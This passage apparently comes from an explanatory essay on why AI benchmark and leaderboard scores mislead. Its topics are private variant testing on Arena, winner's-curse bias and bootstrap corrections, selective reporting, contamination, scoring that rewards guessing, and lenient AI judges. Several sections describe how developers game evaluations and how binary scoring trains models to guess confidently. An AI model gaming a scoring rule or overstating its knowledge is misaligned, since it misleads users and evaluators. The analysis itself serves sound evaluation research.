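Real differences between variants increase the winner's lead but reduce the error in its score, because a clearly better variant usually wins even without luck.

The 2025 preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text and an appendix. The abstract of the version accepted at the NeurIPS conference gives no figure for the gain. With the appendix's assumptions, the table's method gives 32 points for 10 variants and 39 for 20. The 50-point figure is close to the result of the appendix's formula, which uses √(2 ln N) for the expected highest of N draws. That expression is an upper limit, and for 20 draws it gives 2.45 instead of the correct 1.87.

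A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points in their scores. That is hard to reconcile with the preprint's description of final candidates as similar in overall performance, so Arena's complaint that the assumed spread drives the result is fair. But Arena also arrives at its own figure of 11 points by assuming that the variants have no real differences.

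These calculations treat each variant's luck as independent. That would be wrong on a fixed benchmark, where similar models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, but on Arena different users judge each variant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recalculated scores from 135,632 public Arena battles and found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same developer. They had only five pairs, and the result is partly due to the models taking part in separate battles, but it still supports treating the luck of private variants as independent.

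Small advantages can matter at the top. In the same data, most neighbouring models near the top were too close to separate, even before allowing for private testing. The gap between first and second place was significant by an ordinary test, but would not have been if the winner had been the best of 27 hidden variants. Yang and Chen don't claim that it was, and the order mattered little in that case because both models came from the same developer.

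### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

New votes on the released model are unbiased, but if Arena adds them to the old ones, the error from luck shrinks only gradually. Suppose luck has added 14 points to a score based on 3,000 votes. The combined score is still about 8 points too high on average after 2,000 new votes, and 1.4 points too high after 27,000. If Arena discarded the pre-release votes, the bias would disappear immediately, but the new score would be noisy at first.

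The effect of luck on a model's score is greatest when the model first appears on the leaderboard, which is also when a high rank attracts attention. It fades later, as Arena says. The planned provisional label would have covered this early period for the developers that used private testing most. It would not have applied to a developer that tested ten variants, even though that developer's best score could be 10 points too high.

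Luck is therefore unlikely to explain a long rise in the top scores, which would need some other explanation, such as better models or models trained more closely to voters' tastes. The boost luck gives one model shrinks as votes come in. The boost could grow across generations of models if developers tested more variants each time, but only slowly, since going from 10 variants to 50 adds less than 5 points.

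### Which claims each effect distorts

A high Arena score can support several different claims, and private testing doesn't affect them all in the same way.

When a developer chooses which scores to publish, luck makes the published score too high, so it overstates the margin by which voters prefer the model to a rival. The error lasts until the model receives enough new votes.

When a developer tests ten variants that really differ in quality and releases the one people like most, its higher score correctly shows that voters prefer it. But that score can mislead readers about the developer. Suppose company A's candidates average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,220, both with a standard deviation of 20. A tests ten candidates on Arena and releases the winner, which has a true score of about 1,229. B releases one candidate without testing it there, with an expected score of 1,220. A's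 model deserves its higher rank, but anyone who concludes that A is better at building models is wrong, because B's candidates are better on average. More votes won't correct this mistake, because both scores are accurate.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the same reversal in a simulation, and this is the part of their complaint that holds up best. Arena lets anyone test variants, so the opportunity is equal, but comparing two companies is still unfair if one used 27 attempts and the other used one.

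Real differences between variants can also mislead people who treat the Arena score as a measure of general quality. Voting selects the variant that Arena's users like best, which may have a more appealing style without being more accurate or useful. Private testing also gives developers more data they could use to tailor models to those users. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. In their training experiment, increasing Arena data from 0% to 70% of the mixture raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that this doesn't show a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The objection is sound, but the experiment is still evidence that a model can improve much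 more on Arena-style prompts than on other tasks.

A third problem arises when the released model is not the one that earned the score. The developer in the NeurIPS abstract tested 27 private variants and published one, which took second place. Yang and Chen call the Llama 4 entry on Arena an experimental variant, and Singh and colleagues warn that a model on the leaderboard may not match the one the public can use. The score might then be accurate for the experimental version without showing how well the model that people download performs. Fixing this requires testing the released model, because new votes on the experimental version don't measure it.

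A developer can report scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in programming, and another scores 60% and 80%. If the developer lists 80% in both subjects for the model family, the table shows a combination of scores that neither version achieved.

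### Choosing which benchmarks to report

When a developer announces a model on its own website, it chooses which benchmarks to include, whereas on Arena it doesn't choose the test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. They argue that developers use these results less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress.

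A developer that can choose among many benchmarks can give a false impression using only accurate scores. Suppose two models have the same average score over 20 benchmarks, and the gaps between them on individual benchmarks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If one developer publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by 2.4 points on average. If the gaps reflect real strengths, repeating those five tests would confirm the lead. Readers would need the other 15 results to see that the models are equal overall.

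A table in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) shows which of the study's sampled benchmarks developers used for each of 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, for seven releases and a harder version of it for an eighth. They reported the sample's main measure of social bias for only three, and a sycophancy benchmark from the sample for only one, xAI's Grok 4.1. Developers may have used other tests for sycophancy, so the table is evidence of uneven reporting but can't establish that most of them ignored the problem.

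A missing score is also weak evidence of a bad result. OpenAI reported an MMLU score for GPT-5.2 but not for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic reported one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 5, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The omissions may be innocent, since the paper notes that several leading models already score above 90% and the test no longer separates them. It adds that developers may also leave out results because of cost or strategy.

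Secrecy can be a precaution when a test measures whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in what they disclosed, and suggests that some withheld example questions to avoid revealing dangerous information. Readers can't correct for such gaps the way Diamond and Verrecchia's market maker corrects for missing trades, because nobody outside a company knows which tests it ran or how often it withholds a result for an innocent reason.

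Developers can also create the test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) gives the example of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic built and then highlighted when it released Claude Fable 5. A company may have good reasons to build its own benchmark, particularly if existing tests have become too easy, but it also gets to decide which abilities the benchmark measures. OpenAI promoted its o3 model in late 2024 partly with results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI had paid for creating the benchmark and had agreed with its makers to keep the arrangement secret until the release.

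Developers also choose how to run a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that each stage of a test involves choices that can change the result, beginning with the wording of the prompt. A developer can try several reasonable set-ups and, again, publish only the highest score. In 2023, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while outside researchers got 65.2%, according to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues. Both tests gave the model five worked examples before each question. The gap is consistent with favourable selection, but it could also come from an ordinary difference in set-up.

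Outside checks are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. These differences don't show which result was right, and the details that might explain them are often missing. For results reported by both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had provided none.

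## What selection still does when every score is published

Publishing the scores of all private variants would stop developers from hiding the bad ones, but the top score on the leaderboard would still be too high on average, because sorting puts models with lucky scores near the top.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models, one that can solve 50% of all tasks of some kind and another that can solve 50.5%. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", the best result so far.) Both take a test of 500 such tasks, and everybody sees both scores. The higher score averages 51.5%, but the model that earned it can solve only about 50.3% of all such tasks on average, so the winning score is about 1.2 points too high. The worse model wins 43% of the time. If the better model could solve 60%, the worse one would hardly ever win, and the bias would fall below 0.01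 points.

### Rank-induced bias

Xu and colleagues call this error *rank-induced bias* and define it for every position on a leaderboard:

bias at rank k = average of (published score at rank k − true score of the model at rank k)

A model's true score is what it would get on the whole population of tasks that the benchmark samples. The bias at each rank is the amount by which the published score exceeds the true score, averaged over repeated samples. At rank 1, this bias is the winner's curse. Among equally good models, those that come last have scores that are too low for the same reason. The biases add up to zero over the whole leaderboard because sorting rearranges the scores without changing them. A fully published leaderboard therefore overstates the leader's score on average but leaves the mean score of all the models unbiased, whereas a one-sided channel raises that mean.

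More data also reduces this bias, but it does not fix the bias from a one-sided channel. When several models are equally good, their order depends entirely on sampling error. On a test of N tasks, that error is proportional to 1/√N, and so is the expected gap between the leader's score and its true performance. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the bias to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and to a tenth of a point about 63,000.

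The bias grows as more models of similar quality are tested. Suppose ten equally good models each have an independent sampling error of 1.8 points, which is about right for a score near 79% on 500 tasks. On average, the top score will be about 2.8 points too high, or 4.5 points with 100 such models. The record on a fixed test can therefore rise as entries accumulate, even if nobody builds a better model. The rise is slower in practice than in this example because real models tend to fail the same tasks.

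### Estimating the bias by resampling

Nobody knows the true scores, so Xu and colleagues estimate the bias with a *bootstrap*. They treat the published results as the whole population, draw simulated benchmarks from them, and measure how much the winner's score on each simulated benchmark exceeds its published score. The method requires each model's score on each task.

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, keeping all the models' results on a task together. When N is 500, m is 268, which is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down.
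2. Score and rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that came first, and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), or 0.73 here, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each correction applies to whichever model holds that position.

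The resample draws fewer than N tasks because luck has already spread the published scores apart, even among equally good models. In a full-sized resample, these accidental gaps would keep the same model on top too often, making the estimated bias too small. A smaller resample adds enough noise to outweigh them, but if it is too small, the noise also outweighs real gaps and the correction becomes too large. No general rule gives the best size. Xu and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.9 before looking at the results. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, it gives a correction of 1.1 points, while an exponent of 0.4 would give 1.9.

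To test the method, they split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored the leader on the other. The leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 points after it. They also simulated a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified with known true scores, where the correction cut the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single winning score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction can't remove ordinary noise. The correction also subtracts too much when the leader is far ahead. In the two-model example with a ten-point gap, it takes an average of 0.18 points off a score that was almost unbiased.

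### SWE-bench Verified as a worked case

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The benchmark is now nearly saturated. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the top score was 97% as of 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Xu and colleagues used results from February 2026, when scores were lower and still attracted attention.

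The leaderboard then had 173 entries, each a model combined with software that lets it work on code. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%, or 396 of 500 tasks. Averaging the corrections for first and second place gives 0.9 points, so their adjusted score is 78.3%. In the resamples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29% of the time, and the third-place entry, which had solved 394 tasks, came first 26.4% of the time.

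Xu and colleagues also grouped the entries into tiers. For each entry, they found a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of its results in the resamples. Starting from the top, they added entries to a tier as long as all the ranges shared at least one rank. The leading tier contained 13 entries, but it grows to 29 with ranges that cover 99% of the results and shrinks to four if tasks from the same project are assumed to be easy or hard together. The estimated bias at first place is the more robust finding because it hardly changes under that last assumption.

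During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated bias of 0.9 points. Those seven may still have been real improvements, because each earlier record was also a winning score, so part of the bias cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. The estimate also comes from the February 2026 leaderboard, which had more entries than the earlier ones. But a reader couldn't have told a typical record from a lucky draw of tasks by the size of the rise alone.

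### How the bias varies between benchmarks

Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias at first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven. On 12 benchmarks, the leading tier contained more than one model. The table shows five of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated bias | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 |
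| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 points | 1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 points | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |

The two Tau2 tests, which simulate customer service, have the same number of tasks and entries. The bias is twelve times as large on Retail as on Telecom because several Retail models are close to the leader, while the Telecom leader is well ahead. But the Telecom estimate is fragile. Its tasks fall into only three categories, and allowing tasks in the same category to be easy or hard together raises the estimate from 0.18 points to 1.05.

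WildBench has the smallest bias, but another language model grades its answers, and the correction takes those grades as given. If the grader favours one model's style, that model gains on every task, so adding tasks doesn't help. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 350,000 AI judgments. When a single judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, the smallest differences the benchmarks could reliably detect at their usual length ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28 points. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly almost eliminated favouritism towards particular models, but a model's win rate rose by 8.6 percentage points when its answer came first.

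### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Resampling works only for models in the table, which leaves out a developer's private variants. Outsiders seldom know how many of these exist, so Yang and Chen calculate how many a developer could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that its model was better. In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal similarly asked how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn a published finding.

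The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because similar models share much of their luck on a fixed set of questions. If a developer enters 27 copies that all give the same answers, choosing the highest score gains nothing. Otherwise, picking the best can exploit only the part of the luck that differs. If the variants are equally good, each score has a sampling error of σ, and any two scores have a correlation of ρ, then:

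expected luck of the best variant = (expected highest of k standard normal draws) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

For 27 variants, the first factor is about 2. With a sampling error of one point, the best variant's score is 2 points too high if the errors are independent, 1.3 points if their correlation is 0.56, and 0.7 points if it is 0.86.

Yang and Chen divide the published lead by its standard error and calculate how large the result must be for luck to produce it less than 5% of the time. With no hidden variants, the threshold is 1.64. With 27 hidden variants, it rises to 2.31 if the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.86 with one another, and to 2.68 if that correlation is 0.56. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's score. A standard correction that assumes nothing about these correlations would require 2.90.

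### Reading a sensitivity curve

Nobody outside the company can measure the correlation between hidden variants either, so Yang and Chen report a curve instead of a single number. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking that averaged six benchmarks. The model in first place led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, the curve for this lead includes these points:

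| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the lead can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |

The second row means that if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would still be good evidence after the developer had tried eight variants, but not after nine. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried. For the lead to still be good evidence after 27 variants, every pair would need a correlation of at least 0.85. Yang and Chen measured 12 families of related public models on the same leaderboard, and even in the most uniform family the lowest correlation was 0.79. Private variants might be more alike than that, but readers would be unable to check.

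The method uses the lowest correlation because the average can mislead. If a developer has 26 near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a second chance at a lucky score.

Even when all the models are available, the correlation depends on what counts as another version of the test. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems). With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was about 0.9. But a leaderboard that weights both benchmarks equally gets most of its noise from GSM8K, where these variants disagreed much more, and the correlation between their leaderboard scores was only 0.46. That figure assumes that a new version of the test would have different questions on the same subjects.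 If the subjects in MMLU could also change, the correlation would be 0.92, because the variants share strengths and weaknesses by subject.

### Leads that were too small to begin with

Hidden variants made little difference on most of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads in which a model ranked directly above one from another developer. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the other three leads, one is in the table above. Another no longer counted as evidence if the developer had tried three variants, and the last still counted with 27, even under the correction that assumes nothing about how similar the variants are.

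These results compare only neighbouring models, which have the most similar scores because the leaderboard is sorted. If someone had picked 394 pairs of equally good models in advance, about 20 would have passed the test by luck, compared with the three that passed here. The leaderboard may still separate models that are far apart. A failed test shows only that the questions didn't distinguish two models, not that the models are equally good.

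### What neither method can detect

Xu and colleagues assume that the set of models is fixed and that the tasks are drawn independently from a larger population. Their proof also requires groups of exactly equal models with clear gaps between the groups, which they describe as an idealisation. Yang and Chen assume normally distributed errors and take each pair of neighbours as given, without correcting for the sorting that paired them. They also assume that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer that studies its results, changes the model and tries again.

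Neither method works if a model was trained on the test. A model that has memorised the answers does well in every resample and on both halves of a split benchmark, so its advantage looks like ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI also audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. It could do this without having seen the original solutions, because a faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others. But a model that has seen them has an obvious advantage, and resampling would not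 reveal it.

The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the Python projects reviewed code changes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. Removing the luck from a score does not correct this error, because the error is in what the tests measure.

Replacing an overused benchmark can reduce memorisation, but the new one is still subject to the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score on 395 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 44.3%, was about 0.9 percentage points too high.

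## Graders that reward right answers but seldom punish wrong ones

A benchmark score can be misleading even if the developer publishes every result and luck doesn't affect the results. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know", so a model can raise its score by guessing. A grader may also miss wrong answers and count them as right. Penalising errors discourages guessing only if the grader can spot the errors.

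### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because of how benchmarks score answers. Under the usual rule, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

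Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses on those 40, gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70%. That score counts its right answers correctly but overstates its knowledge by about ten points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

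*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no reward for abstaining in the four benchmarks it examined. It adds that the same problem affects training when developers use a benchmark's questions for reinforcement learning. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, a model is rewarded only for a matching number, so training doesn't encourage it to admit doubt. Accuracy can then rise from one model to the next because the models guess more. Gains from more frequent guessing end once a model answers every question.

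### The penalty that makes caution worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right then expects:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty should therefore be:

L = t / (1 − t)

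For a confidence threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, but the version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses 3.

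The *Nature* version uses two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how much the scoring rule can matter. The table's fourth row applies a 1-point penalty to the published results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told always to answer | 21.8% | 20.2% |

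o4-mini looks better on accuracy alone, although it was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini had slightly more knowledge and scored lower because it guessed less.

The same paper tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Leading models from Google, xAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings therefore has a reason to reject a method that reduces errors.

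Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, because a model can't set the right level of caution unless it is told the penalty. When the researchers did this, the answer-twice method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, each model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

### How rankings change

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the most right answers, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest main score, 4.8, with 36% right. The published rates imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, for a score near −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused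 every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

The best models have since improved a great deal. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, but GPT-6 Astra led the penalised score by 44 to 43. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads both measures, so the penalty no longer changes which model comes first. It gets 79% of the questions right and scores 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong.

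Penalties for wrong answers can also change how commercial products rank. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three systems that search a customer's documents before answering. It asked 1,000 questions three times and deducted 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%.

| System | Right | No answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
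| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and the researchers marked any answer to these as wrong, even if it was true. Gemini answered in 98% of these trials. Without this rule, OpenAI's system would still have led Gemini's, but only by about 0.87 to 0.85. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both measures.

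The result also depends on what counts as a proper abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 AI agents would hold back from actions they shouldn't take. It counts an agent as failing if it avoids the action without explanation, because the user then has nothing to act on. Full credit for these silent abstentions would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 percentage points, and the correlation between the new and original rankings would be 0.81. Half credit would hardly change the ranking.

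### Objections to penalties

A penalised score depends on both what a model knows and how readily it guesses. Suppose two models would each be right on 80 of 100 questions, and each is 80% sure of every answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that answers everything scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20, while one that always abstains scores 0, although they know the same amount. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried six scoring schemes on 31 models and found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+ often did. Many of the schemes changed the rankings more than rewording the instructions did.

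This is a good reason not to read a penalised score as a pure measure of knowledge, but plain accuracy has the same problem because it also depends on how readily a model guesses. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would let readers apply their own penalty.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. The *Nature* paper notes that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. It also acknowledges that users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

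Models may not follow the threshold either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points, when it should have stayed level or risen. The models responded far more to the wording than to the stakes. They barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

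Larger models do better, and the four in the *Nature* study abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored worse than if they had refused every question.

### Judges that approve too much

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, or judge. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good answers it accepts, and its *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of bad answers it rejects.

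In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI judges accept valid answers and reject invalid ones on a task with many acceptable answers. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged all of the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

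Overall accuracy hides this weakness when bad answers are rare. About 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

An earlier paper, *Judging the Judges* (2024), offers a way to interpret the two rates. In its model of leniency, a judge assesses some answers properly and guesses on the rest, with a fixed chance of guessing "correct". The share it assesses properly is then TPR + TNR − 1. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% behaves as if it assessed 21% of the answers properly and marked about 95% of the rest correct without assessing them.

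If a share q of answers is good, the judge passes most of the good ones and some of the bad ones:

observed pass rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × (1 − TNR)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are good and the judge has the same TPR of 96% and TNR of 25%. On average, it passes 57.6 of the good answers and 30 of the 40 bad ones, for a pass rate of about 88%. The shop in the opening example also published 88% when the true figure was 60%, because most disappointed buyers never complained. The judge grades every answer, but it wrongly passes three quarters of the bad ones.

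The judge also makes the gap between models look smaller. A model with 80% good answers would pass 92% of the time, so its twenty-point lead over the first model would shrink to about four points.

An imperfect judge can also make a score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, whose scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. For the more lenient judge, the threshold is about 95%. Most of the judges' scores in Jain and colleagues' study were too high, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while the human experts rated 92.8% as valid.

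A lenient judge can also cancel out a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose an answer scores 1 point if the judge accepts it and −3 if the judge rejects it, while abstaining scores 0. If the judge accepts 75% of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining. If the judge accepts 96% of right answers, a right answer scores 0.96 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.84 on average. Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, just as it does with no penalty.

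### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the two rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true share of good answers:

q = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), which is 0.126/0.21, or 60%.

The correction is fragile because dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the pass rate almost five times as large. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is 2 points for the pass rate and about 10 for the corrected figure. A small mistake about the judge's TNR also matters. The table shows the corrected figure when the real TNR is 25% but the evaluator assumes a different value.

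| Assumed TNR | Corrected share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 48% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 68% |

Evaluators usually estimate the rates from a sample that people have also graded, and that sample needs plenty of bad answers to be useful. If 7.5% of answers are bad, a sample of 200 contains only 15 bad ones, and a TNR of 25% estimated from them has a margin of error of about 22 points. When TPR and TNR add up to 1, the judge accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information and no correction is possible. For a judge with rates of 95% and 90%, the divisor is 0.85 and the correction adds little error.

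Evaluators can also combine judges. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, with a largest error of 2.8 points in any model's score. The researchers reduced that error to 1.2 points with a statistical model that jointly estimated each judge's error rates and each model's quality, using human labels for five models. This method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model's work it assesses, and the researchers tested it on only one task.

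Extra judges add little when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, and at 0.66 to 0.71 in MiniMax juries. Better instructions may help more. Anand found that replacing a generic scoring guide with the one designed for the benchmark MT-Bench, including its reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for reliable scores from 18 to 3.

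Replacing the judge with a strict rule can mark correct answers wrong. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first with a format-sensitive rule and then with a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place under the rule to first under the judge. But in a manual check of 28 answers, every error by the judge gave credit for sound working that ended in a wrong answer, so the judge's ranking isn't necessarily correct.

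### Software tests that err in both directions

Programming benchmarks usually rely on automatic tests instead of a judge. The tests can pass bad code if they don't check everything the task requires, which may be one reason the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many changes that passed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* checked the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks had some fault, often because the tests were too strict, and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

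OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified mostly found tests that reject correct code. Of the 138 tasks it examined, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests check for fixes to three.

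The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. If a task's tests had accepted o3's wrong solutions, o3 would have appeared to solve it, and OpenAI would not have examined it. The audit is therefore good evidence that many tests are too strict, but it can't show how many are too weak.

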